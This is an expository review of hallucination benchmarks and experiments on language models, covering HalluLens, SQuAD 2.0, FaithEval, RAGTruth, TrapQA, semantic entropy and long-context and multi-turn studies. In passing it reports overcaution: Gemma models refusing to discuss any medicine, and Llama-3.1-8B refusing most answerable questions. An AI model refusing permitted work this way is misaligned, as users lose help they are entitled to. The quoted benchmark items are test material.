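HalluLens, the benchmark that Bang and colleagues built on their two definitions, includes a task called NonExistentRefusal. It tests extrinsic hallucination with invented names, since no training text can support a description of something that does not exist. Bang and colleagues made some of the names by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produced the animal name "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against large databases of species and drugs. They used language models to generate other names, for businesses, events and products, and searched the web to confirm that nothing had those names. Because models often recognise names they generated themselves, two models generated names and a third combined them.

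The correct response is to decline to describe the thing. A language model judged whether each response treated the name as real, and it agreed with human assessors 94.77% of the time. The false acceptance rate is the share of responses that treat the name as real. Among 13 models from 2024, Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest rates, 11.48% for the swapped names and 2.28% for the names that models had invented. GPT-4o's rates were 65.89% and 18.74%, and Mistral-7B's were 94.74% and 77.98%. The paper reports higher rates for the invented names in its text, but its table shows the opposite for every model. An unfamiliar Latin name may look like the name of a real but obscure species.

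A model can have a low rate without detecting that a name is unknown. Google's Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so they automatically passed that part of the task. A false acceptance can also be fairly cautious. A Claude model described the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering species from Mexico, then added that it could say nothing more with confidence. Agnimo and colleagues, who reuse the task, therefore treat it as a measure of failure to abstain rather than a count of fabricated statements.

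### Facts the model should know

An experimenter also needs questions that a model should be able to answer, to find out whether it is well informed or merely reluctant to answer. PreciseWikiQA, another HalluLens task, uses questions about facts in Wikipedia, on the assumption that the training data included Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 new questions for each evaluation, so no fixed set can leak into later training data. They draw 500 pages from each of ten difficulty levels, based on how central a page is in the network of links. A language model writes a question from one section of each page and, in a separate step, answers it from the same section.

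Bang and colleagues checked a sample of these reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct. The judge model classified answers correctly 95.56% of the time. A model that made no mistakes would therefore probably still appear to hallucinate on a few per cent of questions.

The published hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that a model answered incorrectly. The fourth column below is that rate multiplied by the share of questions attempted, which gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

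| Model | Refused | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of all questions | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.09% | 48.37% | 8.2% | 8.73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 11.6% | 31.62% |
| Claude-3-sonnet | 56.68% | 56.24% | 24.4% | 18.96% |
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 43.3% | 52.59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.85% | 85.22% | 73.4% | 12.73% |

The smallest Llama model gave fewer wrong answers than any other model in the table, but only because it refused to answer most questions. When it did answer, it was wrong almost half the time. Its general tendency to refuse may also explain much of the gap between its average false acceptance rate on invented names (13.18%) and GPT-4o's (42.31%).

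The ranking of the models also depends on the marking scheme. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, GPT-4o leads Llama-3.1-405B by 52.6 to 31.6 per 100 questions. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a confidence threshold of 50%, Llama leads by 20.0 to 9.3. Neither model was told of such a penalty, so the comparison shows how the scoring rule affects the scores of existing answers, not how the models would behave under it.

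GPT-4o and Claude-3-sonnet hallucinated more on the hardest questions, which come from Wikipedia pages with few connections to other pages. This fits the singleton theorem, which predicts errors on facts that appear rarely or never in training data. But how well connected a page is gives only a rough proxy for how often its facts appeared in training. Llama-3.1-405B refused more of the hard questions, and its hallucination rate on the questions it attempted stayed fairly steady.

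The third HalluLens task, LongWiki, uses prompts that call for at least a paragraph. A language model splits each response into separate claims, and another step checks each claim against Wikipedia passages. Suppose that a response makes 20 claims and the passages support 16 of them. Its precision is 16/20 = 0.8. The task sets a target of 32 supported claims, so recall is 16/32 = 0.5, and the combined score, F1, is their harmonic mean:

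$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

Without the recall term, a response could get a perfect score for one safe sentence. GPT-4o had the highest F1, 75.80%, with a precision of 71.03%, so Wikipedia passages did not support about 29% of its claims. Some of those claims may have had support elsewhere in the training data, in which case they are not extrinsic hallucinations.

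Questions based on popular misconceptions are less useful for studying hallucination. Surveys often list TruthfulQA, a test of this kind, as a hallucination benchmark, but Bang and colleagues object that a model which repeats a common falsehood may be reproducing its training data faithfully, which is not hallucination under their definition.

### Passages without the answer

Intrinsic hallucination is easier to test because the prompt contains all the evidence the model should use. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) extended the SQuAD reading test with 53,775 questions that its paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, each of which had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for.

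One paragraph, for instance, mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name. A system that picks the nearest name of a law will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act", but a careful reader will abstain.

The rules for writing unanswerable questions made the test much harder. On SQuAD 2.0, the best of the three systems in the 2018 paper had an F1 score of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for humans. F1 here measures word overlap with the reference answer. When Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the human-written unanswerable questions with automatically generated ones, the best score rose by at least 15 points. For both people and systems, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible but incorrect answer planted in the passage.

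Those systems are long obsolete, but researchers still use the questions. Hajji and colleagues, for example, use them as a proxy for intrinsic hallucination. Some of the questions are mislabelled. In a random sample of 100 labelled unanswerable, Rajpurkar and colleagues found seven that the paragraph did answer. A model that answers those seven correctly gets no credit, so small differences between high scores mean little.

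The test also can't show where a wrong answer came from. One paragraph reports a 2011 conclusion that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question is who discovered the bacterium. A model may have learned in training that Alexandre Yersin did. His name would be a true answer but an intrinsic hallucination, because the task limits the evidence to the paragraph. Another model might misread the paragraph and name the lead author of the 2011 study. SQuAD 2.0 scores both answers zero.

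### Passages that contradict common knowledge

An experimenter can test whether a model reads an answer from the prompt or recalls it from training by using a passage that contradicts what the model learned. The counterfactual part of *FaithEval* does this, and the paper's title gives the example of a moon made of marshmallows. If the passage makes this claim and the question asks what the moon is made of according to the passage, the answer "marshmallows" must come from the prompt, while "rock" almost certainly comes from training.

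FaithEval has 4,992 questions with contexts, according to *aiXamine* (2025), which includes it in a larger set of safety tests. Some contexts are counterfactual, some lack the answer, and some contain documents that disagree. The expected response is "unknown" when the answer is missing and "conflict" when the documents disagree. All three types test intrinsic hallucination. Bang and colleagues report that models often answered from common knowledge when a passage contradicted it. On contexts without an answer, they report a performance gap that ranged from 13.6% to 68.4% across chat models. Newer models were not always more faithful to the context.

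Automatic matching determines the score, so a response's wording can affect the result. The strict version accepts only one expected expression, such as "unknown", so a model that properly responds that the passage does not give the date is marked wrong. A looser version accepts similar expressions. The counterfactual questions are also scored on the assumption that the passage should take precedence, but Bang and colleagues note that the right choice depends on the application. A user who has pasted in a false medical claim may be better served by a correction, but a correction that omits the passage's answer would count as an error.

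### Errors in ordinary retrieval tasks

The tests described so far provoke errors on purpose. *RAGTruth* (2024) instead collects errors from ordinary use of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The data set contains nearly 18,000 responses, and human annotators marked the unsupported words in each. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the responses cover summarisation, question answering and turning structured data into text, and come from six models, namely three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A marked passage may contradict the documents or add information missing from them, and both count as intrinsic hallucination.

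In the part of the data that Agnimo and colleagues use, annotators had marked at least one hallucination in 57% of the responses by Llama 2 13B, 62% of those by Llama 2 7B and 67% of those by Mistral-7B. A single unsupported detail is enough for a response to be counted, so longer responses are much more likely to be included. For Llama 2 13B, the rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of responses and 85% in the longest fifth. The rate could rise this much without the model becoming less accurate as it writes. If every sentence had the same independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of eighteen-sentence responses would contain at least one.

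### How refusals enter the score

A model that abstains can do well or badly depending on the test.

| Test | Type of hallucination | Treatment of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | Extrinsic | Excluded from the hallucination rate, reported separately, and counted as not correct |
| LongWiki | Extrinsic | Reported separately from the accuracy of the claims |
| NonExistentRefusal | Extrinsic | Correct |
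| SQuAD 2.0 | Intrinsic | Full marks for an unanswerable question, zero for an answerable one |
| FaithEval | Intrinsic | Correct only if the context lacks the answer |
| RAGTruth | Intrinsic | No separate score; a response with no unsupported words passes |

A system that abstains on every question in SQuAD 2.0 scores 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable. The same system would have a false acceptance rate of zero on NonExistentRefusal. Its hallucination rate on PreciseWikiQA would be undefined, because it would not have attempted any questions.

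Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable, even for one model, because the tests measure different kinds of failure over different denominators. Bang and colleagues cite a rate of 1.5% for GPT-4o on the company Vectara's news summarisation leaderboard, as of December 2024. On PreciseWikiQA, the model's rate was 45.15% of attempted questions, and on swapped names it was 65.89%.

### Knowledge that the model has but does not use

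Most of these tests can show that an answer lacks support, but not whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tried to separate errors caused by missing knowledge from failures to use knowledge the model has. Their benchmark, TrapQA, also provides error rates for newer models than those in HalluLens: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, all tested without web search or other tools.

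One part of TrapQA consists of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists and one fact that rules out one of them. In an example from the paper, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, given a description of a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model could choose Einstein because of his familiar link to relativity, although the word "not" excludes him.

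Hu and colleagues ran each question in two versions, one that gave only the two scientists' names, so the model had to recall the deciding fact, and one that also gave their profiles. They also asked two separate factual questions, which they call probes, about the deciding fact. One tested whether the model could recall the fact that rules out the wrong scientist, and the other tested whether it could recall that the right scientist fits.

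The table gives the results for the version with names only. "Low" and "high" refer to the amount of reasoning before the answer, and for DeepSeek they correspond to the chat model and the reasoning model.

| Model and setting | Error rate | Error rate when both probes were correct | Share of errors with both probes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini, high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
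| Claude, high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| GPT, high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |
| DeepSeek, high | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| GPT, low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| Claude, low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| DeepSeek, low | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |

With the profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. The models could therefore compare two scientists when given the facts. The probe results show that missing facts do not fully explain the errors. At the low setting, Claude answered both probes correctly for 76.34% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist on 18.99% of those. In every setting, at most 5.50% of the errors were on questions where the model had failed both probes.

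This is good evidence that models make some errors despite having the relevant knowledge, but a correct probe answer does not prove that the knowledge was reliable, because a model that is unsure of a fact may recall it in one run and not in the next. Knowledge also clearly mattered, since error rates were much higher on questions where the model had failed at least one probe (39.74% for Claude at the low setting).

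The evidence that a familiar association caused the errors is weaker. Hu and colleagues derive this explanation from a model of inference in which the prompt activates two competing paths, the correct one and a shortcut. If both paths lead to their answers with equal confidence, the odds of the wrong answer are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \approx \frac{\pi_{\text{shortcut}}}{\pi_{\text{correct}}}$$

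where each π is the frequency of that association in the training data. If the shortcut is 20 times as frequent, the wrong answer has a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. But the derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two paths, which largely builds the conclusion into the premises. If the stated constraint favoured the correct path by 50 to 1, the odds would fall to 20/50 and the probability of the wrong answer to about 29%. Hu and colleagues allow for such evidence in an extension, where the shortcut wins only if its advantage in frequency is large enough.

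Hu and colleagues did not measure the training frequencies. As a partial check, they measured each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if models simply preferred famous names. For Claude at the low setting, the error rate was 17.40% in those cases and 34.19% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or institution, but their data does not test this directly.

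Guessing is another possible explanation. Picking one of two names at random would be wrong half the time, and even DeepSeek's error rate of 37.23% is below that. A model that knows both facts but fails to combine them, and then guesses, would make errors without using any shortcut. TrapQA also counts any response outside the two options as an error, so a model gets no credit for admitting uncertainty. This had little effect on the rates, since only two responses in the names-only runs named neither candidate.

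The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices and requires no knowledge of scientists. Hu and colleagues introduce the idea by asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there. In one of the 500 questions, a mechanic is waiting to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the wrong choice is to walk over without the tractor. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model. There were 211 questions that at least one of the four models got wrong.

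These errors support the idea of a shortcut more directly, because the prompt states the purpose of the trip and the remaining step is common sense. An answer that defeats the stated purpose is close to an intrinsic hallucination, though the contradiction depends on a practical inference as well as the text. The questions are deliberate traps, so the rates do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Comparisons between companies are also uncertain, because Gemini helped write the questions about scientists, while GPT wrote the everyday scenarios and Claude helped vary them.

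More reasoning cut Claude's error rate on the scientist questions by about three quarters but GPT's by only 1.5 percentage points. Gemini made 19 more errors with the high reasoning setting than with the low one.

### Detecting hallucination by asking repeatedly

Outside an experiment, there is no prepared correct answer to check a model's response against. One way to look for hallucinations without one is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy measures how much they disagree. Kuhn and co-authors introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a method for detecting hallucinations.

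Suppose that the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers at a temperature that allows variation. Six name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne, each in a different wording.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A natural-language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another, compares them. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" imply each other in the context of the question, so they belong in the same group. The result is three groups of six, three and one.
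3. Compute the entropy of the groups. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives

$$H = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

If each wording counted separately, the entropy would be $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. Versions with access to the model's token probabilities can use them to weight the answers instead of counting each one equally.

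Self-consistency chooses the most common answer among the same samples. In the example, that answer is Canberra, and its 60% share can serve as a measure of confidence.

Both methods depend on the errors varying from sample to sample. The following table shows what happens when they do not.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 1.30 bits | Canberra (correct) |
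| 10 Canberra | 0 bits | Canberra (correct) |
| 10 Sydney | 0 bits | Sydney (wrong) |

Ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical correct ones, because the entropy formula uses only the sizes of the answer groups. Drawing more samples does not help if the model repeats the error every time. A model can therefore be wrong with an entropy of zero if it has learned a false association or always follows the same shortcut.

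This can severely weaken a detector. Suppose that 70% of a model's wrong answers and 80% of its right answers have an entropy of zero, and the rest have an entropy of 1 bit. A wrong answer then scores higher than a right one in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of pairs, and the two tie in 62%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.55, only slightly better than chance.

Hu and colleagues found a similar result when they tested detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the scientist questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528, and SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares sampled answers, had 0.580. The researchers note that these are often high-confidence errors. Detectors that read the model's internal states did only somewhat better. A checker that compared the candidates against both scientists' profiles, which the model did not have when it answered, reached 0.987, so the errors were easy to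 find with the right documents.

High entropy can be misleading too. One of HalluLens's sample questions is "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" President Truman relieved him of his command, and General Ridgway relieved him by taking over his post. If five samples name Truman and five name Ridgway, the entropy is 1 bit, although each answer is correct on one reading of the question.

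Long responses cause a further problem because two 200-word summaries rarely imply each other in full. Ten samples may therefore form ten groups and reach the maximum entropy whether or not any contains an error. A method that splits responses into claims before comparing them could avoid this, but it would then have to match the claims across samples.

### How well uncertainty tracks hallucination

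Many other scores are meant to measure a model's uncertainty. In May 2026, Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 of them on RAGTruth and the three HalluLens tasks, using responses from Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. For RAGTruth, they had to score the responses that human annotators had already labelled, because new responses would have had no labels. They ran each response back through the model that generated it to recover the probability of every token.

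The scores varied widely and were often weak. The average AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 across tasks. The next table gives the corresponding averages for three other estimators and for a baseline, the number of tokens in the response. Sequence probability is the probability the model gave to the whole response. Claim-conditioned probability is based on whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning of the claim. For P(True), the model judges whether its own answer is correct.

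| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Claim-conditioned probability was among the most consistent estimators, but on RAGTruth it did worse than counting tokens. Token count lost nearly all its value when Agnimo and colleagues compared only responses of similar length. In this comparison, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability still worked for Mistral-7B, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75, but fell to around chance or below for both Llama models. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, was on average no better than guessing on any task.

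Agnimo and colleagues also measured how much discarding the most uncertain responses improved quality. Ranking responses by claim-conditioned probability gave between 19% and 41% of the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring, depending on the task.

No estimator transferred safely from one task to another. Agnimo and colleagues ranked all the estimators on each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks for the same model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task. A developer who picks a detector for short factual answers therefore has little reason to expect it to be among the best for summaries.

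The choice of models limits how far these findings extend. RAGTruth has human labels only for the models that wrote its responses, so the study used small models from that set throughout. These models rarely succeeded on some tasks. Llama 2 7B accepted the false premise in 1,928 of 2,000 questions about invented names, which left only 72 correct refusals to compare with the errors. On that task, a detector that flagged every response would have been right 96% of the time. The results may be quite different for a model that usually abstains when it should.

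## Experiments with long inputs, conversations and tasks

Question-answering tests vary the question or its evidence. Other experiments keep both the same and change how much text surrounds the evidence, where it appears, or when the model receives it. For example, if a model gets the £240 bill wrong only when the file is long, poor arithmetic can't explain the error.

### The position of the evidence

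In an early experiment, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson F. Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In a second task, models had to find the value for a given key in a long data file. Accuracy was lowest when the information was in the middle and improved towards the beginning or end, according to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024). Because the question and documents stayed the same, neither a harder question nor a longer prompt could explain the difference.

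The pattern changed in later models. *HELMET* (2024) tested models with the evidence at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

### Length with and without distraction

"Context rot" is a decline in a model's reliability as its input grows. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, for *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database company Chroma, and found this decline even on simple tasks. Performance also depended on how closely the question resembled the evidence, whether the input contained distractors and how the surrounding text was organised, according to ZenML's summary of the study, also titled *Context Rot*. But longer inputs usually contain more distracting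 text, so a decline with length does not by itself show that length is the cause.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of input length from the model's ability to find evidence. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between them. The problems came from school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exams (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval), plus a task of summing three of 50 listed variables. To check whether the model could still find the evidence, they asked it to recite the evidence and the question, and gave a score of zero if a single character was wrong. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as in the short version, but its accuracy at solving them was 24.2% lower.

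This makes an inability to find the evidence an unlikely explanation. A retrieval failure is still possible, because Du and colleagues tested recitation and problem-solving in separate runs. A model that can copy a passage on request may still overlook part of it while solving a problem.

The first filler consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore replaced them with whitespace, and accuracy still fell. They then moved the evidence next to the question and put the whitespace before both, to remove the effect of distance. The drops were smaller but reached 17% for Mistral-7B and 20% for Llama. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it and the filler changed only the position numbers of the remaining tokens. The table gives the accuracy before and after they inserted 30,000 masked tokens.

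| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Attention dispersion cannot explain these drops, because masked tokens receive no attention and so take none away from the evidence.

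Closed models were more robust. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and none on the variable task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The published results for Claude are unreliable, since the rows for two tasks are identical. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on closed models, which sometimes refused to recite, so the finding about perfect retrieval comes from two small open models.

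### Is masked text a fair test of length?

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes the masking experiment. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked the model for the code. Liu varied the surrounding text but kept the total length and the sentence's position fixed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Text around the evidence | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
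|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 32,000 | 96–99% |
| The same neutral text, masked | 32,000 | 48–54% |
| Statements in the same form as the evidence | 8,000–32,000 | 11–21% |

Visible filler barely reduced accuracy, but masking it cut accuracy by nearly half. Masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions between the visible tokens. Models do not encounter such gaps in training, which may partly explain the drop that Du and colleagues measured.

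Whitespace has a similar problem, as it apparently harms accuracy more than ordinary text does. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of MMLU questions correctly without filler and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Liu did not test neutral text on MMLU beyond that length, and the models tested on retrieval had at most 3 billion parameters. Length may still impair reasoning even if it does little damage to simple retrieval.

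The third row of the table needs more caution. Liu drew the subjects of the competing statements at random from 51 nouns, so a text of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 other codes for the river on average. Nothing in the prompt marked 4821 as the right one, so no reader could have identified it with certainty. Low accuracy here shows that contradictory evidence changes the answer. In shorter texts without a contradictory code, accuracy was 97–100%. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment did not measure the effect of merely similar statements at those lengths. Liu also recorded attention to the evidence, which predicted the loss of accuracy far better than length did.

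Another experiment suggests that length alone does not explain the drop in performance. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models had to process many separate items in one prompt, and their performance fell as the number of items grew. Adding irrelevant sentences such as "The grass is green" raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens but barely affected performance.

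Shortening the input can help whichever explanation is right. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B recite the evidence and then solve the problem from a new prompt that contained only the recited text. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt removes the extra length, the distractions and the distance at once, so the result does not show which caused the errors.

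### Results for 2026 models

The newest models find planted information in very long inputs far more reliably than older models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million tokens on MRCR v2, a test with eight planted items, or "needles", according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). Simon Willison reports on his weblog that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to one million. The Astra scores are OpenAI's own, and the two tests may differ in detail.

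Good retrieval does not guarantee good results on harder tasks. The benchmark in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) includes synthetic tasks, all about 128,000 tokens long. Closed models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did quite well on several of the basic versions, but every model's performance fell sharply as the tasks became more difficult, even though their length stayed about the same.

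*GraphNIAH* (2026) instead varied the input length, using questions about real-world networks. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44% from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 64% at 500,000 tokens and 60% at 922,000. Neither change was statistically significant. Gemini's decline may be due to chance, or the test may have been too small to confirm a real decline of that size.

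Longer inputs can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same mathematics problems when the prompt contained extra material or earlier turns. On IMOAnswerBench, accuracy fell by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Models may therefore do worse with long inputs because they stop reasoning too soon, even when they have found the evidence. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a third factor could have both shortened the reasoning and caused the errors.

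Length may raise the rate of intrinsic hallucination too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The accuracy of DeepSeek V3.1, the best model at the longer length, fell from 95.49% to 90.45%, and its rate of fabricated answers about things absent from the documents rose from 6.35% to 7.71%. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 points of accuracy. The researchers conclude that every model degraded, but one weak model improved from 24.80% to 28.60%, which they attribute to noise.

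### Instructions spread over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compares conversations in which the user supplies the necessary information bit by bit with ones in which the user gives it all at once. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours.

They split the problem into five pieces, called shards. The first contains only the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight, and the others add the purpose, the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before receiving the shard about melting would probably give three hours. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or no shards were left.

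The main experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model received the original instruction. In the second, it received all the shards as a list in one message, which tests whether the rewording lost any information. In the third, the shards arrived over several messages. These are the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, each out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard at a time |
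|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions, with ten runs of each. Models given the shards as a list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the 39% average drop when the shards arrived separately. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 deteriorated about as much as the others.

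Laban and Hayashi divided this drop into a loss of ability and a loss of reliability. For each instruction, they took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as the model's aptitude, an estimate of how well it does in a good run. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

If the ten summaries of one set of documents score 60 at the lower percentile and 80 at the upper, aptitude is 80 and unreliability is the difference, 20. When the instruction arrived in shards, average aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On this measure, models could often still do the task, but their results were much less consistent.

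However, the way aptitude is measured makes that conclusion more likely. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 0 or 100. Suppose a model goes from ten successes in ten runs to only two. Its 90th percentile is still 100, so its aptitude is unchanged, while its unreliability has risen from 0 to 100. Many people would call a fall from 100% to 20% a loss of ability. The result shows that success remained possible, but it doesn't show that the model kept its skill.

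Lowering the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instruction, but it stayed around 30 when the information arrived in shards. The number of messages mattered little. Laban and Hayashi divided 31 instructions into two to eight shards, and both models they tested became much less reliable with only two.

In a further condition, the user repeated all the shards in one last message after the ordinary conversation. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when given the list in a new conversation. Since the last message contained everything the model needed, something in the earlier conversation must have caused the remaining gap. Laban and Hayashi find that models answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their previous attempts. This differs from reasoning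 drift in the narrowest sense, where a model leaves a correct line of reasoning, because here the model sticks with a premature answer.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but attribute it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not to a lack of capability. They report that a method for closing this gap greatly reduces the drop in a range of models. This supports their explanation, but the paper reinterprets the effect more than it replicates it. Rerunning the original conversations with 2026 models would be the direct test.

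### When a model sees its own mistakes

Long tasks raise the same problem, because the model keeps reading its own earlier answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that needs almost no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word and adds its number to a running total. If the words are "apple" (14), "chair" (−3) and "grape" (20), the correct totals are 14, 11 and 31.

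Turn accuracy measures whether each addition is correct, regardless of earlier errors. A model that writes 14, 12 and 32 has made one error, in the second turn, since 32 correctly continues from 12. Turn accuracy fell during the task, so errors became more likely as it went on. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, yet more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain an error.

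Accuracy might fall because the conversation is longer or because it contains more of the model's own errors. In an ordinary run, length and errors increase together. Sinha and colleagues separated them by writing the model's earlier answers themselves and choosing what share of the totals were wrong.

| Comparison | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 and turn 100, with all earlier answers correct | Length of the conversation | Effect of length |
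| Turn 100 with correct answers and turn 100 with some wrong ones | Share of errors in the history | Self-conditioning |

Both effects appeared. Even with a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning and suggest that the model continues the pattern in its history, including a pattern of mistakes. Self-conditioning resembles exposure bias, but over whole turns instead of tokens.

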